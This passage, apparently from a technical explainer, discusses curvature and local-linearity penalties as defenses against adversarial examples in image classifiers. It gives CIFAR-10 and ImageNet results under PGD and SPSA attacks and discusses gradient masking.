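Reducing the slope from 1 to 0.1 makes the smallest perturbation that fools the network ten times larger if the loss has no curvature, but makes almost no difference if the curvature is 100. With a slope of 10, a small perturbation is enough even without curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form for many dimensions, assuming a quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate.

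### Penalising curvature

Lower curvature could have been a side effect of adversarial training. To test whether it improves robustness in its own right, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without using adversarial examples. Their penalty is

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where ℓ is the loss, h is a short distance and z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1. The penalty is zero if the gradient stays the same along that direction. They chose it because the loss tends to curve most strongly close to the direction of its gradient. The penalty takes two passes of backpropagation, compared with about ten for a strong training attack.

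They started from ordinarily trained networks and added the penalty for 20 passes through the data. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Under PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet | Clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
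| WideResNet | Under PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The penalty achieved most of the benefit of adversarial training. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and SPSA, which doesn't use gradients, was less effective, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. Both results suggest that the penalty was not simply masking gradients.

Qin and colleagues later retested the method with a stronger version of PGD that tries each wrong class in turn. Under this attack, the published network had 37.57% accuracy, and a new version with softplus units and a different learning-rate schedule had 45.43%. The original paper had somewhat overstated its network's robustness, but the method still gave some protection against an attack that its designers had not used.

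### Penalising the gap from a straight line

Qin and colleagues' method penalises γ, the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line approximation within the budget. They found that γ depended on the number of PGD steps in the training attack. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and robust accuracy was zero. With four or more, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. Networks trained against a weak attack had apparently learned to curve the loss so that the attack failed, which is a form of gradient masking.

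Their training loss is

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ·∇ℓ(x)|

where δ is the perturbation at which the straight-line approximation is worst, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty keeps the loss nearly straight, and the second keeps its slope small in the direction of δ. A short PGD search finds δ. With only two steps of this search and the first penalty alone, a CIFAR-10 network kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, while ordinary adversarial training with two steps kept none.

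The table gives results for the full method. The CIFAR-10 networks all use softplus. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.27% | 49.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 88.11% | 50.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local linearity penalty | 86.28% | 52.81% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% |
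| ImageNet | Local linearity penalty | 72.7% | 47.0% |

Adversarial training scored slightly higher than the new method under a weaker attack on CIFAR-10, at 55.26% against 54.95%. The stronger attack lowered adversarial training's score by 5.5 points and the new method's by 2.1, which would be expected if the new method produces a network whose loss is closer to linear.

On ImageNet, the new method was five times faster to train, because it used 2 search steps and adversarial training used 30. Qin and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks on only 1,000 images, but the 7-point difference is too large to be mainly sampling error. The advantage disappeared at a budget of 16/255, where both methods kept only about 6% and the penalty reduced clean accuracy to 51.2%. They thought this budget was too large for the task, since some perturbations visibly altered the objects in the image.

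### Linear with a small slope

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues contrast their findings with the 2014 diagnosis, because improving robustness required less curvature, not more. But a linear function is easy to fool only if its slope is large compared with its score. In the earlier 784-pixel example, reducing the total absolute weight from 78.4 to 20 without changing the score would raise the smallest ε that fools the function from 0.117 to 0.46.

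The curvature results are stronger evidence against making networks less linear as a defense than against the linear account of adversarial examples. As that account predicts, a single FGSM step made the ordinary ResNet-18 misclassify most of the images it had classified correctly. But its loss was already much more curved than the robust network's, so making the loss around each image less linear would make an ordinary network less like a robust one.

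It is harder to tell whether low curvature itself protects the network, because reducing curvature tends to reduce the slope too. Qin and colleagues prove that if the network gives the right class probability p, the change in loss predicted by the slope is at most about √(2γ/p), ignoring an approximation error. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, this bound is 0.47. The loss starts at 0.11, so it can't exceed 0.11 + 0.47 + 0.1 = 0.68, which is just too little to change the label.

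In experiments by Qin and colleagues, penalising γ alone gave 49.38% robust accuracy on a smaller CIFAR-10 network and 41.3% on ImageNet. Adding the slope penalty raised these to 51.13% and 47.0%. Both networks with the penalty used softplus, a curved activation, to give the loss a continuous slope that could then be trained to stay nearly constant.
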